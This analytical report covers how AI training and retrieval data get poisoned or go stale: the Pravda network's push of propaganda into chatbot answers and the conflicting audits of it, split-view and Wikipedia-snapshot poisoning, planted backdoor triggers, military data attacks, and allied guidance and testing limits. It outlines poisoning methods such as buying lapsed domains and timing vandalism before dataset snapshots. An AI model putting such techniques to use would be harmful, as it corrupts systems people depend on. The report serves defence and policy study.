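That is the main reason to suspect that the articles are meant for machines. NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The idea was evidently circulating in Moscow, but his remark doesn't show what Pravda's operators intended. Leaked plans from another Russian group, the Social Design Agency, are more explicit. According to Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, the plans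 called for about 200,000 web pages for Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms.

The Pravda network may have other purposes. *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* mentions the theory that it exists to impress Western observers with Russia's influence. DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* describes how the network also gets content from sanctioned outlets past the sanctions. Automated copying takes so little effort that the operators hardly need to choose between these purposes.

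### Two routes into an answer

A false article can reach a chatbot's answer through training data, if a developer's web crawler collected it, or through operating data, if the chatbot finds it while searching the web. People call both "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model).

A search engine can block a bad page the same day, but a claim learned in training may persist until the developer trains the model again. Miller makes the same distinction in *AI Manipulation* and notes that poisoning the retrieved pages works without changing the model.

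Chatbots often cite Pravda's pages, so their retrieval of those pages is well documented. 24tv.ua's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою* reports that in late 2025, almost 10% of the visits that reached the News Pravda site through links on other sites came from Claude. The site has few visitors, so that may not be many people.

The evidence that the network's propaganda reaches chatbots through training data is indirect. CheckFirst's *"Pravda" Network* counted 922 entries related to the network in the Russian Wikipedia and 580 articles citing it in the Ukrainian one, and developers commonly train models on Wikipedia. But a citation does little harm unless the article itself adopts the false claim. The 250-document experiment doesn't settle the question, because it tested whether documents could plant a hidden trigger in a model, not whether they could change its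 answers about the news.

### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

NewsGuard's March 2025 audit tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from the network, according to The Decoder. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* reports that the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of answers, refuted it in 48.22% and did not answer in 18.22%. These percentages are consistent with 151, 217 and 82 answers out of 450, which would be three questions per story for each chatbot. NewsGuard's summary, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), accuses the network of deliberately infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve.

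The opposing evidence comes from Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. On 22 April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to support a false claim.

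Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned well-known claims such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and five used details that appeared only in Pravda's stories. The well-known claims never led to a Pravda citation. The researchers therefore attribute the Pravda citations to data voids, topics that reliable sources barely cover, so a search finds mostly unreliable ones. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

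They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

The wording of the questions could explain much of the gap. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelenskyy ban Truth Social?", which presupposes that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network. He had not, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the story. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and none of the 32 answers cited a Pravda site, according to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*. Timing may also have contributed, because by late April NewsGuard's widely reported audit had put an accurate account of the story on the web.

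Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in 2% of answers to neutral questions about famous stories, 10% of answers to neutral questions about obscure ones, and 50% of answers to leading questions about obscure ones. An audit with 20 neutral questions about famous stories and 80 about obscure ones would find a rate of 8.4%. Another, with 40 neutral and 60 leading questions about obscure stories, would find 34%. Both results would be correct, but readers could not tell from either how often ordinary users get a false answer, because nobody has published a representative sample of what those users ask.

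The Harvard study also has weaknesses. It used only English questions, and 416 answers to 13 questions contain much less information than answers to 416 different questions would. Language probably matters a lot. Pplware describes a test in which Copilot correctly rejected a rumour about a Danish student's death in Ukraine when reporters asked in English or French, but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian.

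Data voids explain the Pravda citations better than they explain the false answers. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, which works out at 14 of the 21, yet it never cited a Pravda site. Its errors could have come from training, other websites or guessing. Alyukov and colleagues think guessing is unlikely to be the main cause, because several chatbots made the same mistakes, but they did not test the alternatives.

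Data voids and manipulation are also compatible explanations. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda targets data voids, since it copies pro-Kremlin stories indiscriminately, including those that Western media cover well. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without targeting them. And an invented event is almost always a data void at first, because honest reporters have not written about it.

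### A test that would separate the routes

Researchers could ask the same model the same neutral questions with its web search switched on and off. They would need three sets of claims: ones that Pravda published before the model's training data ends, ones it published afterwards, and ones that the testers made up and kept off the web. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

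| False claim | Repeated with search off | Repeated with search on |
|---|---|---|
| Published before the training data ends | 12% | 36% |
| Published afterwards | 4% | 30% |
| Never published | 4% | 5% |

With search off, the model agrees with 4% of claims it cannot have read, so that is how often it guesses or simply agrees with the question. The other 8 percentage points in the first row would come from training. In the second row, the rise from 4% to 30% must come from retrieval.

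Even this test would not show that Pravda was responsible, because its stories also appear on the sites and Telegram channels it copies them from. A developer could find out by training two small models, one with Pravda's pages and one without. For retrieval, blocking the network's sites and asking again is enough.

### The audits of 2026

NewsGuard tested five more Pravda stories in January 2026 and found that chatbots repeated them as true in half of cases, according to Pplware. With so few stories, the rise from 33% may only mean that these five were harder. NDR's reporters found the network among the cited sources for two of their 30 queries.

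In July the British think tank Demos published a larger study of a different Russian source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports that the researchers took 50 narratives from ten of the foundation's articles and collected 3,000 answers from five models. About one answer in six supported the claim. A further 31% used it without mentioning its source, and 52% rebutted it, InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports. Flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG* argues that the questions were leading and that Demos did not show that Russia had rigged websites to fool AI models.

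The most favourable result came in August. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR wrote 30 questions based on recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods, and concluded that the chatbots did surprisingly well.

Two months later the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) reported the worst figures so far in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which covers only topics that mainstream media had barely reported. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. But GDI also counted answers that named the Russian source and warned that the claim was unconfirmed, which is arguably what a good chatbot should do. Answers that presented the claim as true made up about 20% of Claude's total and 34% of Mistral's.

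One of the questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Mistral answered it eight times, and its answers ranged from an unqualified yes to saying there was no evidence. A user who asked only once would not know that the next answer might contradict it.

GDI also tried the blocking test on Claude, with a list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim was similar in the two conditions (10 and 13), but the sample was too small to detect a modest effect. Claude may have found the same claims on sites outside the list. If so, blocking known propaganda sites will achieve little while other sites copy their stories.

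These audits support the data void explanation fairly well, because chatbots mostly cope with famous falsehoods and do much worse with obscure ones. The audits offer little evidence that Pravda has changed what models learn in training, but hardly any were designed to detect such a change.

### Why governments are exposed

Alyukov and colleagues argue that ordinary users will rarely see such claims, because they would have to ask very specific questions about poorly covered topics. Intelligence analysts do ask such questions, such as who controls a small village, so GDI's figures should concern them more than the 5% in the Harvard study.

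Many government staff now use the same models as the public. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform offers commercial models, and OpenAI announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would join them, according to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*. The trade publication ExecutiveGov cites the Pravda network as an attempt to manipulate such models. There is no public evidence that a model on GenAI.mil has repeated one of the network's claims.

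Tyler Saltsman recommends small offline models, which his company, EdgeRunner AI, sells for military use. Without web access, these models can't retrieve new propaganda, but they keep whatever they learned in training. A specialised model built from a general one also inherits what the general model learned from its training data.

Analysts have secret sources that could expose a false article, but combining secret and public sources can also backfire. A chatbot that drew on both produced the false report on the Chinese cargo ship. Similarly, a Russian officer on an intercepted call might mention the capture of Volnoye because he read an article about it that morning. A tool that searches both kinds of sources might then present the article and the call as independent confirmations.

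### Data as a military target

Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco expect states to attack such data. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, first published their article as *The Data Is the Target* on 19 November 2026. Homeland Security Newswire also carried it.

Bresnick and Probasco argue that because militaries believe AI systems help commanders make decisions, an enemy has a reason to attack the data centres, networks, undersea cables and data those systems depend on. The systems become more useful with more data, so armed forces add commercial and public sources to what they collect from their own sensors and spies. Each added source gives an attacker another way into the system, and AI makes forged documents and synthetic images easier to produce. Bresnick and Probasco warn that an attacker who only wants to fool a targeting system may also cause economic losses,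 civilian harm and possibly escalation.

A country might forge commercial satellite images to make an empty factory look like a missile base, hoping that its enemy will waste bombs there. If families have moved into the factory, the bombing would kill them. The enemy's AI system might also classify the fake base as preparation for an attack and recommend striking first.

Some of what this argument describes has already happened. Armed forces use these systems in war, and in the cargo ship case a false finding nearly led to a military operation, though nobody has shown that an enemy planted anything. Drones have also hit data centres. According to Millennium Post's *Future of Warfare*, Amazon said that drones struck two of its centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026 and that debris damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said the centres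 supported enemy military and intelligence work. The next morning, people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi could not pay for taxis or check their bank balances.

The danger that one state will corrupt the data in another's military AI, and that civilians will die or a conflict will escalate as a result, is still a forecast, with no confirmed public case. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* lists data poisoning among the failures that researchers have observed in experiments with leading models, which makes the forecast plausible but gives little indication of how likely it is. States do have a motive. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, discusses how the United States might covertly make an adversary's AI less reliable, and warns that it must expect the same in return.

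The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* is more sceptical that the danger is new. It says these weaknesses are similar in kind to existing cyber risks, and that escalation would probably depend on the damage done, whether or not AI was involved. But it accepts that the speed and opacity of AI leave more room for misperception and miscalculation. That seems right, and the two positions differ less than they appear to, since a forged missile base would be dangerous mainly if someone acted on it too quickly.

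An attacker also has some reason not to plant falsehoods on the open web, because they could mislead the attacker's own country. Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases, so both sides in that war may have relied on models trained on much of the same public text.

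## The 2025 allied guidance on securing AI data

The Minab strike and the false report on the Chinese cargo ship came within about a year after the US government published advice on keeping AI data trustworthy. The NSA released *AI Data Security*, a 22-page information sheet, on 22 May 2025. It wrote the sheet with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and Britain.

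The guidance is meant for organisations that use AI in their daily work, especially defence suppliers, owners of national security systems, civilian federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It is advisory and carries no penalties. Binding duties on training data come from laws such as the EU's AI Act.

The agencies address three risks. The first is the data supply chain, which covers everything an organisation takes from others, including models trained elsewhere. The second is maliciously modified data. This covers poisoning, but the agencies also include some unintentional faults here, such as duplicates, missing dataset descriptions and unrepresentative samples. The third is data drift, which arises only once a system is in use.

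### Ten practices

The agencies recommend ten practices, which serve four aims.

| Aim | Practices |
|---|---|
| Know where data came from and whether it has changed | Use reliable sources and track provenance; check files with hashes; sign approved versions |
| Keep unauthorised people away from it | Process it on trusted infrastructure; classify it and limit access; encrypt it; use certified storage |
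| Limit what a leak would reveal | Mask or blur personal details; erase old drives securely |
| Notice new problems | Repeat risk assessments |

Most of this advice is ordinary computer security, and much of it protects the data's secrecy more than its reliability. The two goals overlap, since keeping people from opening a file also keeps them from changing it. But they can also conflict, because masking replaces real details with realistic invented ones, and the NSA notes that adding random noise to protect privacy can make a model less accurate.

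The first practice is to use accurate data, and its main advice for finding it is to prefer authoritative sources. This advice would not have saved the school in Minab, because the outdated record was in the authoritative database.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. A very crude hash would be the sum of the digits on a number plate. For the plate 8K-417, the sum is 20. Changing the plate to 8K-418 raises the sum to 21, which reveals the change, but swapping the last two digits to make 8K-471 leaves the sum at 20, so this hash would miss it. It is practically impossible to find two files with the same cryptographic hash. SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash, has about 10⁷⁷ possible codes, and changing a single letter in a file produces a completely different code.

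An intruder who changes a file can also replace its hash, and a digital signature guards against this. The person who approves the file has a private key, a secret number that software combines with the file's hash to produce the signature. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. The agencies want organisations to sign the original data, and anyone who later revises it to sign the revision. They recommend newer kinds of signature that even a quantum computer should be unable to forge.

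A provenance log records each step in a file's history. In one common design, every entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who changes an old entry must also rewrite all the later ones to avoid detection. The agencies advise developers to check the database's certificate before each training run, and to abandon the run and audit the database if the check fails.

The customs service from the invented example could apply all three to its files, with these results:

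| What goes wrong | What the checks reveal |
|---|---|
| A disk fault garbles the baker's file | The hash no longer matches |
| An intruder changes the label and recalculates the hash | The signature no longer matches |
| An analyst changes the label and later denies it | The log has the time and the analyst's signature |
| The camera reads a B as an 8 | Nothing |
| A bribed clerk signs 200 invented search reports | Nothing, until someone doubts one of them |

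In the last two rows, the data is false but passes every check. The camera's software recorded the wrong plate before anyone calculated a hash, and the clerk was authorized to sign. The log is still useful against the clerk, because once investigators discover one invented report, they can find everything else with the same signature.

The agencies acknowledge this limit when they discuss content credentials, which are signed details about a file's origin and editing. They quote earlier guidance that such details cannot by themselves show whether the content is true.

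The sheet contains a small example of the problem. Its section on risk assessments cites NIST's risk management framework as publication 800-3 instead of 800-37. The Australian web edition of the NSA sheet, dated a day later, has the same mistake. Both documents are authentic, and a digital signature on either would not have revealed the error, because a signature only verifies who signed a document and that it hasn't changed since.

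Certificates have a similar weakness. The agencies suggest that buyers ask suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from *known* compromised data, but a supplier that had never looked for any could honestly sign this. A buyer would learn more from evidence that the supplier's filters work, which the agencies also suggest requesting.

### Web addresses whose contents change

Much of the sheet's advice about web data goes back to Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They pointed out that the curators of many image datasets publish a list of web addresses with captions instead of the images themselves, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Each developer then downloads the images separately. One such list, LAION-5B, has five billion entries.

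The picture that a developer downloads may therefore differ from the one the curators saw. A website's owner can replace it at any time, and anyone can become the owner by buying the web address after its registration lapses. The researchers call this split-view poisoning. They estimated that in 2023 an attacker could have spent $60 to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 41,000 images, or 0.01% of another large dataset, COYO-700M. In a test on their own copy, altering 1,000 images was enough to make a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

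Carlini and colleagues bought some lapsed web addresses and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have corrupted. They answered every request with an error message and did not poison anyone's data. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them this way and found none, since the one suspicious address belonged to a speculator who was using it to show advertisements.

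The remedy is for curators to publish a hash of each image, so that download software can discard any image that no longer matches. This stops the attack completely, but it can also discard most of a dataset. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the available images, probably almost all of them harmless ones that a website had resized or compressed. A more tolerant kind of hash would keep those images, but an attacker could design an image to get past it.

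Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles twice a month on a known schedule, so a vandal who edits a page just before it is copied can get a falsehood into the copy, even if volunteers correct the live page minutes later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could corrupt 6.5% of English articles this way. The agencies repeat that figure but omit the study's caveat that editing limits and bans would probably prevent anyone from reaching it. To reduce the risk, Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or hold each copy back while moderators finish their corrections. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%.

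Neither remedy works for pages that a crawler collects from the open web, because nobody reviewed an original version. For such pages, the agencies suggest consensus, which means trusting an item only if it appears on many websites. That would stop an attacker who controls only one site, but not the Pravda network, which has hundreds. It would also discard a true story that only one local newspaper had reported.

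The NSA advises organisations that cannot properly check web-crawled data to avoid it for now. Few government offices could follow this advice fully, because the commercial language models they use were trained on such data. These offices can only ask the developers what they did to clean it.

### Since the 2023 study

Some curators acted on the warning, and six of the datasets now come with image hashes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool. But three large datasets released after the study's first version had no hashes. Hashes also achieve little if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but for each, only one of the six most popular download scripts checked them.

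*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that documents from Poison Fountain, a feed of intentionally corrupted text, have appeared in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages and a major source of AI training text. The errors include a nonexistent version of the Python programming language.

The feed generates a new document for every request. In a sample of 2,000 documents, each error the researchers confirmed by hand appeared exactly once. Searching the web for a telltale phrase therefore finds only the feed, and the researchers had to rely on the archive's own crawl records. A list of hashes of known bad documents would also fail, because each request produces a new document. The consensus rule might work well here, since no other website repeats the errors.

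The documents' presence in the archive does not show that any developer trained a model on them. Quality filters may have removed them first, and a developer would have to search its own dataset to find out.

### The gap in existing security practice

*Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), a brief for the Atlantic Council, examines how much of this problem existing security standards cover. It divides AI data into seven components, including training data, test data, a model's parameters and the software interfaces through which people use the model, and compares the risks to these components with established controls.

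Many of the risks are familiar. If a company leaves its training data on a server that every employee can open, it needs access control, as it would for payroll records. Sherman found at least two risks that familiar controls do not address: poisoned training data and backdoors. Encryption and access control protect data after an organisation has collected it, so they do not help if the text was already poisoned on the website it came from. Someone has to filter it out, and existing standards contain little guidance on how to do that.

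This comparison of documents agrees with the experimental evidence. It also suggests that when a university website offers a dataset, a buyer should ask the supplier whether the university made it or whether anyone can upload files there.

The agencies call filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and say that prescribing precise methods is currently impractical. Their suggestions include software that looks for statistically unusual examples, and groups of models that vote. The partition defence is a strict version of the voting approach.

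The agencies also recommend adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. Five months later, the 250-document experiment cast doubt on this advice for backdoors, although the advice may still be sound for false claims about medicine or the news.

NIST (2025) explained some of the difficulty in a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, published two months before the sheet. Poisoning that damages a whole model usually shows up in ordinary performance tests. Filters also work better when a larger share of the data is poisoned, so poisoning less data makes an attack weaker but harder to notice.

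One filter in the catalogue tests each training example and leaves it out if it makes the model less accurate. The bribed clerk's reports would probably pass, because they concern only vans with green tarpaulins and would hardly change the model's accuracy on ordinary traffic.

NIST cites research showing that, without some assumption about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data. Suppose florists' vans almost never carry contraband. In the customs files, 200 honest reports of clean florists' vans would look just like the clerk's 200 reports about green tarpaulins. An investigator would need evidence from outside the dataset, such as a witness to the searches, to tell them apart.

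NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training, but it lists several real cases. In 2016 Microsoft had to withdraw Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter conversations, after less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted altered samples of a type of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious software, which led to that ransomware being misclassified.

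All three systems kept learning from new material after release. A police force or an intelligence service that retrains its model on users' corrections gives attackers a similar opportunity. The agencies therefore want user feedback to meet the same security standards as the original training data.

### Monitoring for drift

The NSA describes data drift as natural and expected. One of its examples is a data source that switches from miles to kilometres. In another, two companies merge, staff start to open different files, and a security model wrongly flags the change as an attack. The agencies advise operators to compare incoming data with the training data, monitor the model's outputs, and retrain the model regularly on recent examples. In fields such as healthcare, they want this monitoring to be continuous, so that staff notice a problem before it affects patients.

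In the customs example, suppose motorcycles made up 5% of the vehicles in the training data. About 50 of the next 1,000 vehicles should then be motorcycles, and chance alone would rarely take the number below 36 or above 64. If guards count 200, the traffic has clearly changed, and many of the vehicles are now of a kind that was rare in the model's training data. This check takes little work because nobody needs to know which drivers are smugglers.

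The same check can miss the most important change. If ten smugglers switch from vans to motorcycles, the motorcycle count rises from 50 to 60, which is within the normal range. But a motorcycle is now far more likely to be carrying a smuggler than the model estimates. The guards could discover this only by searching vehicles, including some that the model had not flagged.

As a rule of thumb, the agencies treat slow changes as a sign of drift and abrupt ones as a sign of tampering. This is a reasonable first guess, but it can be wrong. A switch from miles to kilometres is abrupt but not malicious. An attacker can add poisoned data slowly, and a backdoor causes no visible change until someone uses the trigger.

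Retraining can even help an attacker. NIST describes detectors for cyberattacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on recent sensor readings because a plant's normal behaviour shifts over time. An attacker who inserts false readings into that data can train the detector to accept them, and it may then miss the real attack. Retraining to correct for drift therefore requires checking the new data.

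### Later advice and evidence of adoption

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) followed in October with guidance on AI supply chains, and revised it in March 2026 with agencies from seven other countries, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Its summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists new sections on quarantining outside data and testing how models perform.

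Under the quarantine advice, an organisation puts outside data on an isolated computer, scans it automatically for malicious content and signs of poisoning, and moves it to internal systems only if it passes. The scan can catch only the kinds of poison its designers know how to recognise. For performance tests, the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that the reference data must also be sound, since comparing a model with a poisoned standard is meaningless. It also says more plainly than the 2025 sheet that hashes and signatures check data only against its source and cannot detect changes made before publication.

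The Australian guidance makes a less careful claim about how common poisoning is. It says that "joint reporting on AI data security" confirmed that attackers are already poisoning training data. This apparently refers to the May 2025 sheet, which says that malicious actors use data poisoning but names no incident. If so, the Australian guidance presents the sheet's general statement as a confirmed fact. It also mentions 2025 research in which "several organisations" had been victims, but gives no number or details.

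There appear to be no public figures on how many organisations follow the 2025 sheet. The best available evidence on adoption concerns image hashes, which are among the sheet's easiest measures to implement, yet their adoption has been mixed.

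## The National Academies report and the limits of testing

The allied guidance explains how to protect data but sets no numerical limit on how often a system may fail. Engineers who build aircraft, reactors and medical devices have worked to such limits for decades. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that systems that learn from data fall short of them, partly because of how these systems depend on data.

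The committee studied physical systems such as self-driving cars, medical robots and power grids, not chatbots, and described the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. AI models have improved a great deal since then, but the number of tests needed to show that a system rarely fails has not changed.

### How engineers set a reliability target

Safety engineers first list the ways a system could hurt people or damage property and estimate how likely and severe each harm would be. They then have to bring the risk below a level society will tolerate. The National Academies committee describes this level as a social choice that engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to work out together. The tolerable level also depends on the setting, so it can differ for the same aircraft between airline and military service.

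Engineers divide the permitted risk among the system's parts and often assign each part one of four safety integrity levels. Traffic lights might need only level 1, while electronic flight controls need level 4, which typically requires more backup equipment and stricter testing.

Civil aviation has some of the strictest targets. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines an "extremely improbable" failure in *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) as one that nobody expects during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of a given type. Engineers usually take this to mean about one failure in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. In 2022 the risk of death on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, someone who took one flight a day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

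The committee contrasts a target of 10⁻⁹ with image recognition, where the best model it cites classified 97% of pictures correctly on a standard benchmark. It gives the target without a unit, so the comparison is loose. A car camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, and a model that misreads 3% of them makes 3,240 mistakes an hour. Most of these do no harm, because the same pedestrian appears in many pictures. Safety depends on how often the mistakes lead to an accident. But the committee concludes that existing learning methods cannot close the gap on their own, and that conclusion hardly depends on the unit.

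### Data as the specification

A conventional safety component has a written specification, such as "open the valve within 0.2 seconds if the pressure exceeds 10 bar". A reviewer can trace that requirement to the code that implements it, and a tester can raise the pressure and time the valve.

Nobody can write a rule that defines a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so developers collect pictures, label the pedestrians and train a model to recognize the pattern. The National Academies committee therefore treats the training examples as the specification. This specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible picture, so safety depends on the model responding appropriately to situations the examples don't cover.

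This makes a wrong label more serious than an ordinary data error. If the customs files wrongly list a baker as a smuggler, a model that flags bakers meets its specification, and comparing the model with its training data will not reveal any fault.

The committee found that developers should specify how much training data each component needs and how the data must vary, such as in weather or lighting. They should also test whether a model relies on coincidental patterns in its data. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. The committee wants better tools for specifying and collecting data, and wants the public to know which data sources developers used.

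The report's most troubling finding is that developers cannot check some of the assumptions behind these systems before use. A model can detect that something is new only if its training data varied in the relevant way, and developers cannot foresee every new situation it will encounter.

Current practice is often far from what the committee wants. Thomas Dietterich, a committee member, said that companies often collect training data as a side effect of ordinary business (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). Police crime records are one example of data collected this way.

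### How many clean tests a target demands

Without a written specification to check, developers have to rely heavily on testing. If a system fails with probability *p* on each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

The chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, where *p* is the failure rate. After *n* clean tests, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications. A surgeon with 100 such operations has shown only that the complication rate is probably below 3%.

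| Target | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 failure in 100 | 300 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Below 1 in 100 million miles | 300 million miles |
| Below 1 in a billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours |

These numbers apply only if the model passes every test. A single failure raises the requirement for the 1-in-10,000 target from 30,000 tests to about 47,000. A better model is more likely to pass, but it takes just as many tests to show that it meets the target.

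The third row is the standard that *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses for a self-driving car as safe as the average human driver. By 2020, Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Twenty million miles without a fatal failure would have shown only that the rate of such failures was below about one per 7 million miles. Waymo has driven far more since, but it had to put its cars on the road to do so.

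To demonstrate the aviation target by testing alone, 1,000 aircraft would have to fly day and night for about 340 years. Aviation engineers cannot do this either, so they combine testing with written specifications, backup equipment and analysis of how each part might fail, but they have much less to analyse in a learned component.

### How a clean test record can mislead

The 3/*n* rule assumes that testers can recognise a failure and that the tests resemble later use. Unreliable data can make both assumptions false without causing any test to fail.

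Suppose the customs service trains a new plate reader on the output of its old software, which reads every B as an 8. It then tests the new reader on 30,000 photographs, using the old software's output as the answer key. The new reader makes the same mistake, so its answers match and it passes every test. If one plate in 50 contains a B, the real error rate is 2%, which is 200 times the target of 1 in 10,000. The committee recommends that a separate team collect the test data, but this would help here only if that team read the plates itself.

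The tests may also be less independent than they look. If the 30,000 photographs are video frames from 100 vans, they are closer to 100 tests than to 30,000, and finding no failures shows little more than that the failure rate is below 3%.

A valid test result can also become outdated if the system's inputs change. Suppose a system never fails on vans but fails on one motorcycle in 50, and motorcycles make up 0.1% of traffic. A test of 30,000 vehicles will include about 30 motorcycles and has a 55% chance of finding no failure at all. The overall failure rate is 1 in 50,000, well within the target. If smugglers and other drivers switch to motorcycles, and motorcycles grow to 20% of traffic, the rate rises to 1 in 250.

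The National Academies committee cites studies in which models trained on data from particular MRI scanners lost accuracy on data from other machines. It also describes a racing drone that beat a human champion but lost easily to human champions after the organisers changed the track slightly.

Testing is also unlikely to expose an attacker's trigger. If none of the 30,000 test vans has a green tarpaulin, the tests can't detect the backdoor the bribed clerk created. Even if one honest van in a million had one, the test would have only a 3% chance of including such a van. And a failure rate averaged over ordinary traffic means little when a smuggler can choose to use the trigger every time.

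### What the Air Force study found

An earlier National Academies committee addressed such attacks in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report for the US Air Force. It found that tests on data kept out of training can catch attacks that push performance below the required level, but that testing against every possible trigger is "intractable".

The committee therefore recommends making attacks hard to carry out and adding monitors that detect falling performance during use. Testers can deliberately plant a backdoor in a model and check whether the monitor detects it when it activates. This is a useful test of the monitor, but it cannot show that the real model has no backdoor. A monitor that tracks overall performance could also miss a trigger that makes the model fail to detect one aircraft.

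Attackers can corrupt military data without breaking into a computer. The committee warns that camouflage and deception can poison training data, labels and operating data. For example, an army could park its missile launchers under farm netting whenever a satellite passes. Analysts would label the pictures "farm", and a model trained on them would learn to mistake launchers under netting for farms. The committee also notes that an attacker who alters the test data can leave an important situation untested.

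Retraining on battlefield data carries the same risk as retraining in NIST's industrial plant example, because an enemy controls part of what the sensors record. Keeping the training data on a separate network reduces the risk of tampering but slows the updates that keep a model current.

According to the study, many attacks from academic research are impractical because they require free access to the model, which military systems have defences against. This criticism is fair for much of the research, but it does not apply to poisoning web text. The attack in the 250-document experiment, which came two years later, needed no access to the finished model.

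The study makes two formal recommendations on these risks. One is to research the trade-off between resisting attacks and performing well, since models that resist attacks better often become less accurate. The other is to apply the Pentagon's "zero trust" strategy to all the Air Force's AI systems, which would require every person, device and program to prove its identity and permissions repeatedly, even inside the network. The committee also found that defences built for known attacks do not work against new ones.

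The strategy promises military targeters "trusted, tagged, and labeled data" that they can use with confidence. Zero trust would make it harder for an intruder to change a target record, but it would not correct one that was already out of date.

### What industry standards require of data

Each industry has its own safety standards. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers faults, while ISO 21448 covers cars that work as designed but meet a situation they cannot handle. A gap in the training data can cause this second kind of failure. Aviation uses DO-178C for software, and medical device makers follow ISO 14971 for risk management.

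The National Academies committee reports that many such standards do not directly address machine learning and that some forbid certain uses of it. They mostly regulate the process, for example by requiring manufacturers to identify hazards and retest a system after changing it. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim. ISO/IEC TS 22440, an international specification for AI in safety functions, was still a draft when the committee wrote its report. The committee cites no standard that sets a general limit on the share of wrong labels.

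A single limit would probably not work anyway, because a label error matters more in some situations than in others. The committee describes a method that sets data requirements separately for each situation, or scenario. Here is how a carmaker might apply it to pedestrian detection, with invented numbers:

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Right turn across a pedestrian crossing, at night, in rain |
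| Accuracy | The camera model misses at most 1% of pedestrians |
| Amount of training data | 160,000 labelled images |
| Variation | Street lights on and off; light and heavy rain; children, wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles |
| Labels | At most 0.1% missing or wrong |
| Test data | A separate team films crossings in other towns |

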